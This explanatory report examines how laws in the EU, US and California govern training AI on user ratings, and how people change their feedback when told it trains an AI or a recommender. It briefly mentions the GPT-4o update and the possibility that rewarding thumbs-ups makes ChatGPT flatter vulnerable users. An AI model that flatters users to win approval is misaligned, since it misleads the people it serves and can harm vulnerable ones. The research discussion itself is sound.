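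If a user gave a video a thumbs-up and ratings were among the main criteria for recommendations, the platform would have to disclose that it uses ratings. This comes closer than the GDPR's requirements to explaining what her behaviour does. But the platform only has to explain why it suggests something to her, so it could comply by telling her that her ratings affect her own recommendations, even if they also change what other people see.

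Article 27 of the Digital Services Act doesn't cover a user's thumbs-up in ChatGPT. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*, and Freshfields points out that the duty to publish main parameters doesn't apply to search engines. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional obligations that come with the designation. An older EU regulation does require search engines to publish the main parameters behind their rankings, but the Commission's Omnibus proposal would repeal it.

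The designation may also leave out most of what people do with ChatGPT. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the designation leaves conversations largely uncovered. Asking for the names of candidates in a local election should fall under the law, while discussing whom to vote for may not. The email to the landlord needs no web search, so it looks more like the second case.

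OpenAI must assess the risks created by its search service and "related systems", including harm to users' mental well-being. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue that the chat function could be one of those systems. If this argument succeeds, OpenAI might have to examine whether rewarding thumbs-ups makes ChatGPT flatter vulnerable people, and approved researchers could request data to check. This would help outsiders investigate the effects of ratings, but it wouldn't require OpenAI to put an explanation next to the button.

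### Deception and quiet changes in the United States

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The main federal rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces it, treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

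This rule penalises misleading people more readily than staying silent. A company that promised never to train on her chats and then did so would clearly risk a penalty. The risk would be much lower for a company that said, vaguely but accurately, that ratings "may" help improve its models. A complaint about her thumbs-up would be stronger if she had switched off training, since a reasonable person could think that setting covered rated conversations too. The company would again point to its help page, and the FTC would have to decide whether an explanation there corrected that impression.

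In February 2024 the FTC warned AI companies that they could be acting unfairly or deceptively if they start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms or privacy policy. This was guidance based on existing law, not a new rule. It applies most directly to ratings a company has already collected. If the company collected them under a promise not to train on them, adding a sentence to its privacy policy might not free it to do so. Anthropic's 2025 change of terms was much more open, since existing users had to respond to a form.

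The FTC has forced a company to delete models built on data from misled users. In 2021 it alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, had told users it would apply face recognition only if they turned it on, when for most of them it was on by default. It also alleged that the company kept photos after promising to delete them when users deactivated their accounts. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the face recognition models and algorithms it had developed with users' photos. Because the case settled, no appeal court considered whether the FTC could have imposed that remedy in a contested case.

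### California's training-data law

California's privacy statute requires larger businesses to tell people, at or before collection, what categories of personal information they collect and for what purposes. The GDPR also requires companies to state their purposes, and both laws leave room for general wording.

A separate law, AB 2013, covers training data whether or not it is personal. Since 1 January 2026, developers of generative AI offered to Californians have had to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets. The summary must describe the types of data and state whether the datasets include personal information. For labelled datasets, it must also describe "the types of labels used". A thumbs-up on a reply is a label in the ordinary sense, so this requirement fits ratings better than the AI Act's broad category of user data does.

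AB 2013 also requires a description of "how the datasets further the intended purpose" of the AI system. An informative description would explain that the company uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to make replies more like those users approve of. But a company could also comply by writing only that user feedback helps the assistant give better answers, and the law gives a regulator little basis for demanding more.

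The law defines training to include testing and validation, so it may cover a user's rating even if the company used it only to compare two versions of a model. The European summary probably doesn't cover that use.

xAI sued California in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law while the case continued. AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, so California would have to enforce it through more general consumer law.

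### Ratings without names

A company might remove a user's identity from her rating before training on it. The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous information, but deleting her user ID may not make the rating anonymous, because the attached conversation could still contain her address and her landlord's name. The company also collected the rating while it was linked to her account, so it already had to tell her what it would use the rating for. If she objects after the company has removed that link, it may be unable to find her rating.

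The other rules don't depend on whether the data identifies her:

| | Must the company disclose that it trains on ratings? | Must it explain what they reward? | Does the rule reach anonymous ratings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes, as a purpose | Not clearly | No, but notice is due at collection |
| AI Act summary | Yes, but perhaps only as "user data" | No | Yes |
| DSA, Article 27 | Only how they affect recommendations | Partly, and only on platforms | Yes |
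| FTC Act, Section 5 | Only if silence would mislead | Only if silence would mislead | Yes |
| AB 2013 | Yes, in a summary | In general terms | Yes |

Some rules therefore still apply to the rating after her name is removed, but they require only general descriptions published for everyone. A company can meet them without telling her what behaviour her thumbs-up rewards. None of these laws would clearly have required OpenAI to warn users about the reward based on thumbs ratings before the GPT-4o update.

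## What people do when told their choices train an AI

Telling users more than the law requires could change how they behave, and therefore the data they supply. The most direct evidence on whether it does comes from experiments by Lauren Treiman, Chien-Ju Ho and Wouter Kool at Washington University in St. Louis. They told some participants that their choices would train an AI and did not mention this to others. The participants were playing a bargaining game, which is very different from rating a chatbot, but it shows whether people will pay to influence what an AI learns.

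### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, one player (the proposer) suggests how to split a sum of money, say $10, and the other (the responder) accepts or rejects it. Both get their shares if the responder accepts, and neither gets anything otherwise. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject low offers. Offers of around a fifth of the total have about a 50% chance of rejection, according to *Neural mechanisms underlying social conformity in an ultimatum game*.

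In the ultimatum game, people reject low offers largely to stop the proposer from profiting. *Social preferences trump emotions in human responses to unfair offers* reports that responders rejected 33.3% of unfair offers in the ordinary game, but only 6.5% in a version where rejection did the proposer no harm. Rejection is therefore a kind of feedback that responders give up money to provide.

If an AI learns from these rejections, they can also change its later offers. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that developers train an AI proposer simply to earn as much as possible from $10 splits. Responders accept 95% of $4 offers and 75% of $2 offers. The AI then earns more on average by offering $2:

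$$\$6 \times 0.95 = \$5.70 \qquad \$8 \times 0.75 = \$6.00$$

If responders accept only 60% of the $2 offers, each of those offers earns the AI $4.80 on average, and training favours offering $4. By rejecting some low offers, responders can teach even a purely selfish AI to make fairer ones.

### Paying to make an AI fairer

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), 213 people played the responder for 24 rounds. The offers ranged from $1 to $6 out of $10, and supposedly half came from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants that their choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and on every round showed them a picture of a webcam and the words "Offer used to train AI". The other 103 participants heard nothing about training.

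The informed group rejected more unfair offers, which the researchers defined as $3 or less. Its members may have been trying to get better offers for themselves later, so a second experiment, with 335 people, added a group who would train an AI that only other participants would face. That group also rejected more unfair offers than the uninformed group did.

The paper shows acceptance rates only in charts, but its test statistics and group sizes imply roughly these effects on the rejection of unfair offers:

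| | Difference from uninformed group, in standard deviations | Chance that a random informed person rejected more than a random uninformed one |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, AI they would face | 0.36 | 60% |
| Experiment 2, AI they would face | 0.62 | 67% |
| Experiment 2, AI others would face | 0.69 | 69% |

Chance would be 50%, so the effects are moderate and the groups overlap a lot. People training an AI for strangers rejected about as many unfair offers as people training one for themselves, though a difference of up to about 0.3 standard deviations could have gone undetected. In the second experiment, informed people also rejected more $4 offers, which the researchers had classed as fair. Knowing about the training may have raised the amount they considered fair.

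Participants gave up very little money. Their bonus was 5% of what they had earned in one randomly chosen round, so rejecting a $2 offer cost less than half a cent on average, and rejecting all twelve unfair offers cost about 5 cents. WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, the university's account of the later experiments, puts the cost at "a few bucks", which is closer to the amounts shown on screen than to what people stood to lose in 2023. As Treiman and colleagues acknowledge, people accept more unfair offers when the stakes are higher, so they might also be less willing to give up money to train an AI if the amounts were larger.

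Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, found the same change in behaviour across five experiments, each with roughly 200 to 300 people. In one, they removed the webcam picture in case it made people feel watched. People told their choices would train the AI still gave up money to make it fairer, according to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*.

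Feeling watched may affect how people play the game. *Rejection of Unfair Offers Can Be Driven by Negative Emotions* describes a variant in which the proposer never learned of a rejection. People rejected an 8:2 split 58.3% of the time when the experimenter could see their choice and 31.3% of the time when nobody could. But in the AI experiments the researchers recorded everyone's choices, so observation alone can't explain why the informed group behaved differently. It is harder to rule out that people who were told about AI training guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

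The informed participants still rejected more unfair offers when they returned two or three days later, even though the researchers had told them they were no longer training an AI. Treiman and colleagues conclude that the behaviour had become a habit. But the first session lasted only about five minutes, so participants may have remembered how they had played and repeated it. Either way, users who learn that their behaviour trains an AI may not go back to how they behaved before, even after training is switched off.

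### Principle, self-interest or reflex

Anyone who would face the AI could gain from making it fairer. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, removed that incentive in three experiments by having participants train an AI *responder*, which would accept or reject proposals that they or other participants made in a later session.

Suppose you will later propose a split of $10 to an AI trained on your choices. You can keep $8 if it has learned to accept $2, but only $6 if it has learned to reject anything below $4. Accepting unfair offers during training would therefore earn you more both immediately and later, but participants still rejected them.

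Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. Two earlier studies, reported in *Cognitive reflection predicts the acceptance of unfair ultimatum game offers*, give this some support. They found that people who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the tendency to check a tempting first answer before giving it, accepted more unfair offers. But someone can also think carefully and decide to reject an offer, against her own interests, because she doesn't want an AI to reward greedy proposals.

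In WashU's account of the 2024 paper, Kool suggests a less flattering explanation, that hearing about AI training may simply bring out people's ordinary dislike of unfair offers without making them think about the future. If so, their choices aren't strategic feedback, which people give to influence what the system does later. This matters to a company that wants to predict how users will react to a disclosure. Strategic users would change their behaviour again if the company explained its training method differently, but people merely reminded of fairness might not. Treiman and colleagues didn't tell participants in their 2023 experiment how the AI would learn, so that experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

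### Opting in without reading

Chatbots don't remind users with every message that their behaviour is training data. Users are more likely to get a consent screen with a link to further details. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) tested something much closer to that.

The researchers wanted to know which part of a consent process changes the data. People who agree to training may differ from those who refuse. Knowing about the training may be enough to change people's behaviour, or their behaviour may change only after they read how their data will be used. The first experiment varied whether players of the ultimatum game could opt in to AI training, and whether they could read how their data would train an AI for future participants.

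Most people opted in, and most chose not to read the information. Those who opted in without reading it behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected unfair offers more often.

People who opt in without reading know that their choices will train an AI, but not much about how those choices will affect it. Many of the chatbot users Malki and colleagues surveyed were in a similar position. If the result carries over to chatbots, this general awareness does little to change how people behave, and adding a consent box wouldn't change the data much either.

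The result seems to conflict with the earlier experiments, in which people changed their behaviour after learning about the training. A likely reason for the difference is that participants in 2026 could skip the details, while in 2023 the information was in the game's instructions and appeared again on every round, so participants could hardly miss it.

In a second experiment, Treiman and colleagues compared brief notices with detailed ones. People spent about the same time reading each kind, and their behaviour changed by a similar amount. Presumably they skimmed the longer notice, or stopped once they found the part that mattered to them. The researchers measured how people played, so people who read the longer notice might still have learned something that didn't affect their play.

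### Whether the readers were different already

Participants chose whether to read the information. Those who did may have been more conscientious, more interested in AI or more concerned about fairness, and might have rejected more unfair offers even if they hadn't read it.

An invented example shows how hard this is to rule out. Say 20% of people read the notice and reject 60% of unfair offers, while the other 80% don't read it and reject 40%. Two quite different explanations fit these figures:

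| | Reading changed people's behaviour | Readers already differed |
|---|---|---|
| Readers reject | 60% | 60% |
| Non-readers reject | 40% | 40% |
| A similar group with no notice would reject | 40% | 44% |

If reading the notice changed people's behaviour, a group that never saw it should reject about as often as the non-readers. If the readers were already stricter, that group should reject slightly more often than the non-readers, because it includes its own share of strict people.

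Treiman and colleagues found that people who opted in without reading behaved similarly to those who were unaware of the training. This fits the middle column better, but the evidence is weak because the two explanations' predictions differ by only four percentage points. If individual rejection rates have a standard deviation of 40 points, a study would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that difference.

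A better test is to compare everyone who *could* read the notice, whether or not they did, with everyone who couldn't. The researchers controlled that option, so the two groups should contain the same mix of people. Provided that the option affects only those who use it:

$$\text{effect of reading on readers} = \frac{\text{rate with the option} - \text{rate without it}}{\text{share who read}}$$

In the example, the group with the option rejects 44% of offers. If the group without it rejects 40%, reading raised the rejection rate of the 20% who read by 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 points. If the group without it also rejects 44%, reading had no effect. A company could run the same comparison by offering a random half of its users an explanation of its training.

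The experiment provides less evidence about people who refuse consent, because few participants refused and a choice about a $2 offer reveals nothing very private. The woman with the landlord has more to lose than they did if she lets a company train on a conversation about her rent arrears.

### Two kinds of behaviour in one dataset

A company that gives users a notice and then trains on all their choices together will mix informed and uninformed behaviour. In the example, the overall rejection rate is

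$$0.2 \times 60\% + 0.8 \times 40\% = 44\%$$

which describes neither the readers nor the non-readers. A model trained on these choices would learn that people usually accept an unfair offer. That is wrong for the readers, who usually reject one.

The average can also change because more users read the notice. If the company redesigned its notice and half of users began to read it, the overall rejection rate would rise to 50%, even if the rates for readers and non-readers stayed the same. This assumes that reading the notice causes the difference between the two groups. Engineers who didn't know about the redesign might conclude that users had become more demanding. An A/B test would avoid this mistake as long as both versions came with the same notice, because each would have about the same share of readers.

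Treiman and colleagues recommend documenting these shifts in behaviour and accounting for them. A company could record whether people had opened the explanation before giving feedback, then check whether those who had behaved differently from those who hadn't. It would also need to track past notices, since people in the 2024 experiments still behaved differently after their part in the training had ended.

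Even then, the company would have to decide which group to learn from. Treiman and colleagues tend to describe the change in behaviour as a bias, which it is if the aim is to predict what people do when they aren't thinking about AI. But someone who accepts $2 because it is better than nothing hasn't said that an AI *should* offer people $2. If the aim is to train an AI that treats people fairly, her choice may be more informative when she knows the AI will learn from it.

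Conscientious behaviour can still be poor training data. In GovTech's article, Treiman gives the example of people who drive especially carefully because they are training a self-driving car. A car that learned only from careful driving might be more dangerous in a city where drivers often run short yellow lights.

### Leaving or contributing less

People who learn that they are training an AI can also stop supplying data. Participants in the ultimatum game have little opportunity to do this because they have signed up to play, so the best evidence comes from a stock photo website.

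In August 2020 Unsplash, a platform with about 360,000 contributors, released a dataset of 25,000 of their nature photos for uses that included training commercial AI. *Strategic Behavior and AI Training Data* (Peukert, Abeillon and colleagues, 2024) compares contributors whose photos were in the dataset with those whose photos were not. Unsplash had used an automatic "nature" tag to pick the photos from those its editors had featured. The order in which the photos appeared was unrelated to their popularity or that of their photographers.

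Contributors with photos in the dataset left Unsplash at a higher rate than usual, and those who stayed cut their monthly uploads by about 40%. Professionals and more successful photographers reacted most. Contributors with several photos in the dataset cut back almost twice as much as those with one. Their activity on Instagram didn't change, so they hadn't lost interest in photography. The response grew after more capable image generators became widely known.

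This use put contributors off even though they had already agreed to let anyone use their photos without paying, including for profit. The study may understate the effect of finding out, because any contributors who never heard about the dataset had no reason to react. Some of the comparison group may also have been put off, because Unsplash released its whole collection for non-commercial research.

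Withdrawal changed the mix of photos as well as their number. New uploads became about 5% less varied and 30% less novel compared with what was already on the site. Novelty fell mainly because photographers who uploaded more novel work cut back more, while individual photographers' uploads were no less novel than before. Peukert and colleagues estimate that opening the whole collection to commercial AI would have halved the flow of new photos.

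Other workers may react similarly. In *Labor as Capital*, a survey experiment about AI and workers' knowledge, people given information about AI were more likely to say they would refuse extra monitoring or withhold documentation of their work. These are stated intentions, and it is easier to tell a researcher you would refuse monitoring than to tell your employer.

People can also hold back from an AI service without changing how they behave elsewhere. In an experiment with 610 people, Erlei, Abbas and colleagues (2026, *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff*) found that a vague risk of a data leak made participants less willing to adopt AI personalisation but didn't affect how they bargained afterwards. Companies are also vague when they tell users only that their data "may" train a model, although a leak is more alarming than training.

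Photographers have stronger reasons to withdraw than most chatbot users. They supply finished work, and an AI trained on it could compete with them for customers. A thumbs-up has no market value, and someone who dislikes how a company uses it can stop rating and keep using the chatbot. Experts, such as programmers who correct a coding assistant all day, are more like the photographers. They could worry about training their own replacement, and losing their corrections would hurt the company more than losing a casual user's ratings. Some people are glad to help, though, and users told Cooper and Zafiroglu that they wanted to contribute to AI development.

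### From bargaining to ratings

The ultimatum game is more like implicit feedback than like a thumbs-up. A responder who accepts $2 gets $2, and the choice trains the AI as a side effect. Similarly, a developer who accepts a suggestion in Cursor gets some code. If she knew that acceptance was a reward signal, she might reject a usable suggestion to discourage a style she dislikes, but she would then have to type the code herself. A thumbs-up gives the user only a way to express her opinion, so she loses almost nothing by changing it. Informed users might therefore change their ratings more readily than their working habits.

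People in the game also largely agree on what a better AI would do. Nearly everyone would like fairer offers, so informed people push in the same direction and their average choice moves. Chatbot users differ from each other in what they want. If some responded to learning about training by rewarding short answers and others by rewarding warm ones, many individual ratings would change but the average might hardly move. The experiments therefore don't show which way informed ratings would move, or whether they would become more accurate.

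A ChatGPT user also has far less influence over the model than participants in the game might have thought they had. The 2023 participants expected to meet an AI trained on their own responses, while ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users. A user who cared only about results might not bother to change her ratings. But the people who rejected unfair offers in 2025 weren't following their financial interests either, so users may still rate on principle even if their effect on the model is negligible.

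People may respond more to training when they can see its effects, as they often can with a recommender. Researchers have tested how people behave with a music player that learns from them.

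## How people adapt to a recommender that learns from them

A listener who enjoys a country song may skip it anyway because she doesn't want her music service to play her country all week. If the service treats the skip as a dislike, it records something false about her taste, which may be what she intended. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) modelled such choices in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* and tested the model with a music player they had built.

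### Choosing with later songs in mind

In the model, a service makes a recommendation $Z_t$ at each step *t*, and the user responds with some behaviour $B_t$, such as skipping a song or pressing a like button. The benefit *U* to the user depends on both. A *naive* user picks whatever is best at that moment:

$$B_t = \arg\max_{B}\, U(B, Z_t)$$

A *strategic* user picks a policy π, meaning a rule for responding to every recommendation, that gives the highest expected total over all *T* steps:

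$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi, A}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(B_t, Z_t)\right]$$

Here *A* is the algorithm as the user believes it to work, which may be quite different from the real one.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the country song is worth 3 points to the listener and ten more songs will follow. Each further country song is worth only 1 point, because one was enough for her, and each song of another kind is worth 2. She believes that eight of the ten will be country if she hears this one out, but only two if she skips it.

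| | This song | Next ten songs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listens | 3 | 8 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 12 | 15 |
| Skips | 0 | 2 × 1 + 8 × 2 = 18 | 18 |

A naive listener listens to the song to the end, while a strategic one skips it. Skipping loses the listener 3 points but gains 0.6 points for each later song, so the strategic listener would also listen to the end if fewer than five songs were left.

Her choice also depends on how she thinks the algorithm learns. If she thought the service learned only from likes, she could listen to the whole song without pressing like and get 3 + 18 = 21 points. The service would record a skip in one case and a full play in another, even though her taste is the same in every case.

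The model therefore predicts that strategic users, unlike naive ones, will change their behaviour if they learn something new about the algorithm or have more future recommendations to plan for.

### The music-player experiment

Cen and colleagues recruited 750 people online and kept 657, after excluding 28 for technical problems, 50 for failing attention checks and 15 for extreme behaviour. Each participant listened to popular songs from 16 genres in two five-minute sessions. They could like, dislike, skip or restart a song, or jump ahead in it.

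The researchers told half the participants that an algorithm would learn their preferences and recommend music to them at the end, and told the other half that their behaviour would help show what music people in general like. Both groups knew that someone would learn from their behaviour, but only the first expected to benefit personally.

In the first session, the researchers asked everyone to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify. Before the second, they randomly gave each participant one of three instructions. One group got the same request again, another was told that the algorithm would now pay more attention to likes and dislikes, and the third was told that it would pay more attention to how long they spent on each song. In fact, the player chose every song at random in both sessions, so differences between the groups can't be due to one group getting better music.

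In the second session, people who had read that likes mattered gave an average of 11.7 likes and dislikes, while those who had read that listening time mattered gave 6.4. After adjustment for the first session, the likes group gave 2.9 more than the group that learned nothing new, and the listening-time group gave 3.0 fewer. The lower number suggests that people normally assume their ratings count, and give fewer when they hear that something else counts more. The message about listening time didn't change how long people listened on average. It may have led them to stay longer with some songs and cut others shorter, but the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.06).

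Expecting personal recommendations also led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, make 3.0 more skips within the first five seconds of a song and click 6.9 more times on the player's other controls. They spent about a fifth less time on each song. Like the people who turned down money to make an AI fairer, they seem to have made an immediate sacrifice, giving up time listening to songs they enjoyed to influence later recommendations. The increase in likes and dislikes was 4.7 among people who used music services more than once a week and 1.5 among those who used them less. This fits the model, since frequent listeners have more to gain from good recommendations.

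If this result carries over to other products, people give more feedback when they expect it to improve their own service than when it only helps a company learn about users in general. A company that trains a shared model would then have a reason to let users keep thinking their ratings are mainly for their own benefit.

### Whether participants were just complying

Someone who reads that likes matter may press the button more often simply because the researchers seem to want it. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains their results:

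- Each participant saw only one account of the study's purpose, and neither account mentioned any button. Yet people who expected recommendations behaved differently on every measure.
- People who read about listening time gave fewer likes, although their instructions didn't mention likes.
- Younger and older people reacted differently to the prospect of recommendations. Those under 35 mostly skipped faster, while older participants mostly rated and clicked more.

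The argument from the study's purpose is the most convincing. The fall in likes is weaker evidence, because a participant trying to please the researchers could infer that likes matter less when listening time matters more. The age difference was statistically clear only for fast skips.

One result doesn't fit the model well. If people used what they knew about the algorithm to get better recommendations, those who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly to that information. Cen and colleagues found no sign of this, which they call surprising, although they could have missed a difference of up to about a third in the size of the response. They suggest that people already assumed from experience that likes are the best way to influence a recommender. Some participants with nothing to gain may also have just been trying to help. The experiment is therefore good evidence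 that people change their feedback when they learn how a system uses it, but weaker evidence that they do so because they expect to benefit later.

No one measured whether strategic behaviour gets people better recommendations, and Cen and colleagues leave the question open. A listener who skips a song she likes may therefore miss the song without getting better recommendations in return.

### What people do on their own accounts

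After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithm or "hide" things from it. About 47% described doing so on the services they normally use, 28% did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough. The researchers had ChatGPT sort the answers in ten separate sessions, and the 47% is an average with a standard deviation of 19 percentage points. The question also gave examples, such as giving a song a thumbs-up just to get similar ones, which may have prompted some people to agree.

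The answers show that a single reaction can be a misleading sign of what someone likes. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. Another sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists. A third liked and disliked YouTube videos regardless of taste, and sometimes left the room while they played, to be "purposefully unpredictable". Several used private browsing or kept separate accounts.

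In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) report that nearly 60% of 100 American TikTok users said they acted to shape their feed. The participants came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and were older than TikTok users in general. Around 30% said they would behave differently if TikTok had a private mode that didn't affect recommendations. Some of them said they would watch videos they like but now avoid because they don't want to "clog" their feed.

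Users who skip items strategically are acting on folk theories, their informal explanations of how a system works. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes how these theories change with experience and guide what people do to improve their feeds. To interpret a strategic skip, a company would therefore need to know what the user believed about its algorithm, and that belief could be wrong or out of date.

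### Exaggerating a difference

Haupt and colleagues also show with a mathematical model how strategic behaviour could harm people with unusual tastes. In the model, a platform first shows each new user a mixture of videos and records what they watch. It then recommends one kind of video, assuming that the earlier choices reflect the user's real tastes. Users belong to either a majority or a minority group. Both groups like mainstream videos, and each also likes its own kind, which the other group never likes.

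Suppose a minority user likes 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of her own group's. With the other values that Haupt and colleagues use, she gets 0.6 units of enjoyment in the trial period if she watches everything she likes, half from each kind. But she has a 19% chance of watching some mainstream videos and none of her own group's. The platform would then take her for a majority user and recommend videos she never likes. Being classified correctly is worth 1.8 units to her later, so the expected totals are:

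$$\text{watches what she likes: } 0.6 + 0.808 \times 1.8 \approx 2.05$$
$$\text{avoids the mainstream: } 0.3 + 1.8 = 2.10$$

She does slightly better by refusing videos she would have enjoyed. Majority users have no such reason to distort their choices.

According to Haupt and colleagues, she will also watch her own group's videos even when she doesn't like them. This gains her nothing in this example, because avoiding the mainstream already guarantees that the platform classifies her correctly. But it could help on a platform that required positive evidence of her tastes. One person in the TikTok survey reported watching videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they weren't interesting.

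This behaviour harms other members of the minority. If most of them avoid mainstream videos, the platform will infer that the group dislikes such videos, and a member who does watch one will look even less like a minority user. Haupt and colleagues prove that, in a model with two groups, each member would do at least as well if the rest of her group stopped distorting their choices.

But honest ratings can also serve a minority badly. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a recommender that explores little and tolerates a small loss of accuracy, so it can ignore the minority's tastes altogether. The paper proves that under certain conditions, if everyone rates honestly, majority users get their favourite items and minority users get popular items they don't like. People with unusual tastes may therefore have to either exaggerate them or let the system ignore them.

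Haupt and colleagues propose, among other remedies, that the platform tell users it won't base recommendations on mainstream videos, so that minority users can watch them without risk. The platform would lose some information and might classify people less accurately, and users would have to believe the promise. Still, the proposal shows that telling people more about an algorithm needn't make them more strategic, because they have no reason to distort a choice if they know it won't affect their recommendations.

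### Whether the controls do what users expect

TikTok advises people who want a better feed to "simply use and enjoy the app". It also has a "Not Interested" option, which users can reach by pressing and holding a video or opening the Share menu. In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) used automated accounts, which let them vary one behaviour at a time, to test how well this works.

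The researchers first trained accounts to like a topic by searching for it, watching 25 of the results, and then watching every video on that topic among the next 200 in the feed. They copied these accounts' viewing histories to new ones to compare ways of rejecting a topic from the same starting point. In a test with cooking videos, these made up 30.5% of the next 200 videos if an account kept watching them, 16% if it skipped them, and 4.75% if it marked them "Not Interested". The last figure was not statistically different from the share shown to an account with no interest in cooking.

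The accounts that pressed "Not Interested" had watched each cooking video first, so TikTok's system received two conflicting signals, and the explicit one had more influence. In ten of fifteen longer runs across three topics, pressing "Not Interested" reduced unwanted videos significantly more than skipping them did. In the other five, the two worked about equally well.

Kaplan and colleagues then had some accounts resume watching the topic. They counted a relapse if those accounts got significantly more videos on the topic than the accounts that kept rejecting it.

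| Topic | Share of feed without interest | Share after showing interest | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 8.5% | 44.5% | 5 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Fitness | 1.5% | 38% | 4 of 5 runs | 2 of 5 runs |
| Sports betting | 1.5% | 44.5% | 2 of 5 runs | 1 of 5 runs |

A feed that brings back a topic when the user starts watching it again isn't necessarily faulty. Someone who returns to cooking videos seems to have changed her mind, and most people would want a recommender to respond to that. But someone trying to stop gambling may watch a betting video in a weak moment without wanting to see more. In one of five runs, the feed responded to renewed watching even after the account had explicitly rejected the topic.

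Many TikTok users say the control doesn't work. Kaplan and colleagues point out that an effect can be real but smaller than people expect. Someone who skips every cooking video and still gets one in every six may reasonably think nothing has changed. The accounts were also more persistent than most people would be, and they never liked, shared or commented on anything. The percentages may therefore not hold for ordinary users.

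The results suggest that people who skip items to steer their feed are roughly right that this works, but that rejecting an item explicitly usually works better. Users who don't know they can reject items explicitly have to rely on skipping, which means giving up videos or songs they like.

### When a system takes strategy for taste

Users' strategic behaviour can benefit a company as long as its algorithm stays the same. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) gives the example of a film service that sorts people into horror fans, comedy fans and people who like both. Suppose a viewer likes 80% of horror films and 40% of comedies (invented figures). If she clicks on everything she likes, the service classifies her as liking both and recommends an equal mix, so she clicks on 60 of every 100 recommendations. If she ignores every comedy, the service classifies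 her as a horror fan and she clicks on 80, so she gets films she prefers and the company gets more clicks.

These records can mislead the company when it predicts how users would respond to a different algorithm. Suppose it considers demoting violent films, so that this viewer would mostly see comedies. She has never clicked on a comedy, so the company predicts almost no clicks. But she would adapt to the new algorithm and click on about 40 of every 100. The company might then abandon a worthwhile change because it greatly overestimated the loss. Cen and colleagues prove that such a prediction can even forecast a loss where there would be a gain. More detailed models of users don't solve this, because the company still lacks data on how people would behave under an algorithm they haven't used yet.

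Adding more detailed categories can make things worse. The viewer gets a good feed because the service wrongly classifies her as a pure horror fan. If engineers add a category that fits her clicks more closely but leads the service to recommend films she likes less, her strategy stops working. She may then have to distort her choices further, which can leave both her and the company worse off.

Trials of new algorithms can mislead in a similar way. Users might press "like" more because the new recommendations are worse and they are trying to change them (Cen et al., 2024).

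Once a system has learned from such behaviour, the effects can outlast whatever prompted it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a social purpose. The campaign changed what people engaged with, the recommender learned from this, and engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended. These users were responding to a prompt and probably weren't trying to steer the recommender. But a notice about how a system learns is also a prompt, and a recommender could learn from how people respond to it in the same way.

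A company might instead use signals that users don't think about, such as how fast they scroll. Cen and colleagues expect this to work only until users find out and start to scroll strategically too, which would leave the company needing another signal and less trusted by its users.

Cen and colleagues argue that companies should give people less reason to be strategic. Users have to benefit from behaving naturally. It isn't enough that they can't gain by misrepresenting their tastes, since that would also be true of a service that recommended only videos everyone dislikes. They suggest offering a choice of algorithms, such as a personalised feed and a chronological one, and better ways for users to say what they mean. If the woman with the country song could tell her service that she likes the song but wants to hear country only occasionally, she could listen to the end.

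## Whether informed people give more accurate feedback

People often change their feedback when they learn how a system uses it, and the change may be an improvement. Listeners in the music-player experiment gave more likes after reading that likes mattered. They may have been reporting their tastes more fully or exaggerating them, and the number of likes doesn't show which. Ultimatum game players who read how their choices would train an AI rejected more unfair offers, but there is no correct number of rejections to compare theirs with.

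### What accuracy means

Feedback is accurate if it comes close to a known target. One target is the rater's considered preference, the judgement she would give if she had time to think and nothing to gain or lose. Another is the task's true score, such as whether code runs or legal advice is right. A tenant who gives a thumbs-up to bad advice about withholding rent may accurately report her opinion while giving the training process wrong information about the law.

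Ratings can miss their target because they scatter, as when people are careless or in different moods, or because they all lean the same way. Averaging over many ratings reduces scatter but leaves a shared lean untouched. For the average of *n* independent ratings:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{lean}^2 + \frac{\text{scatter}^2}{n}$$

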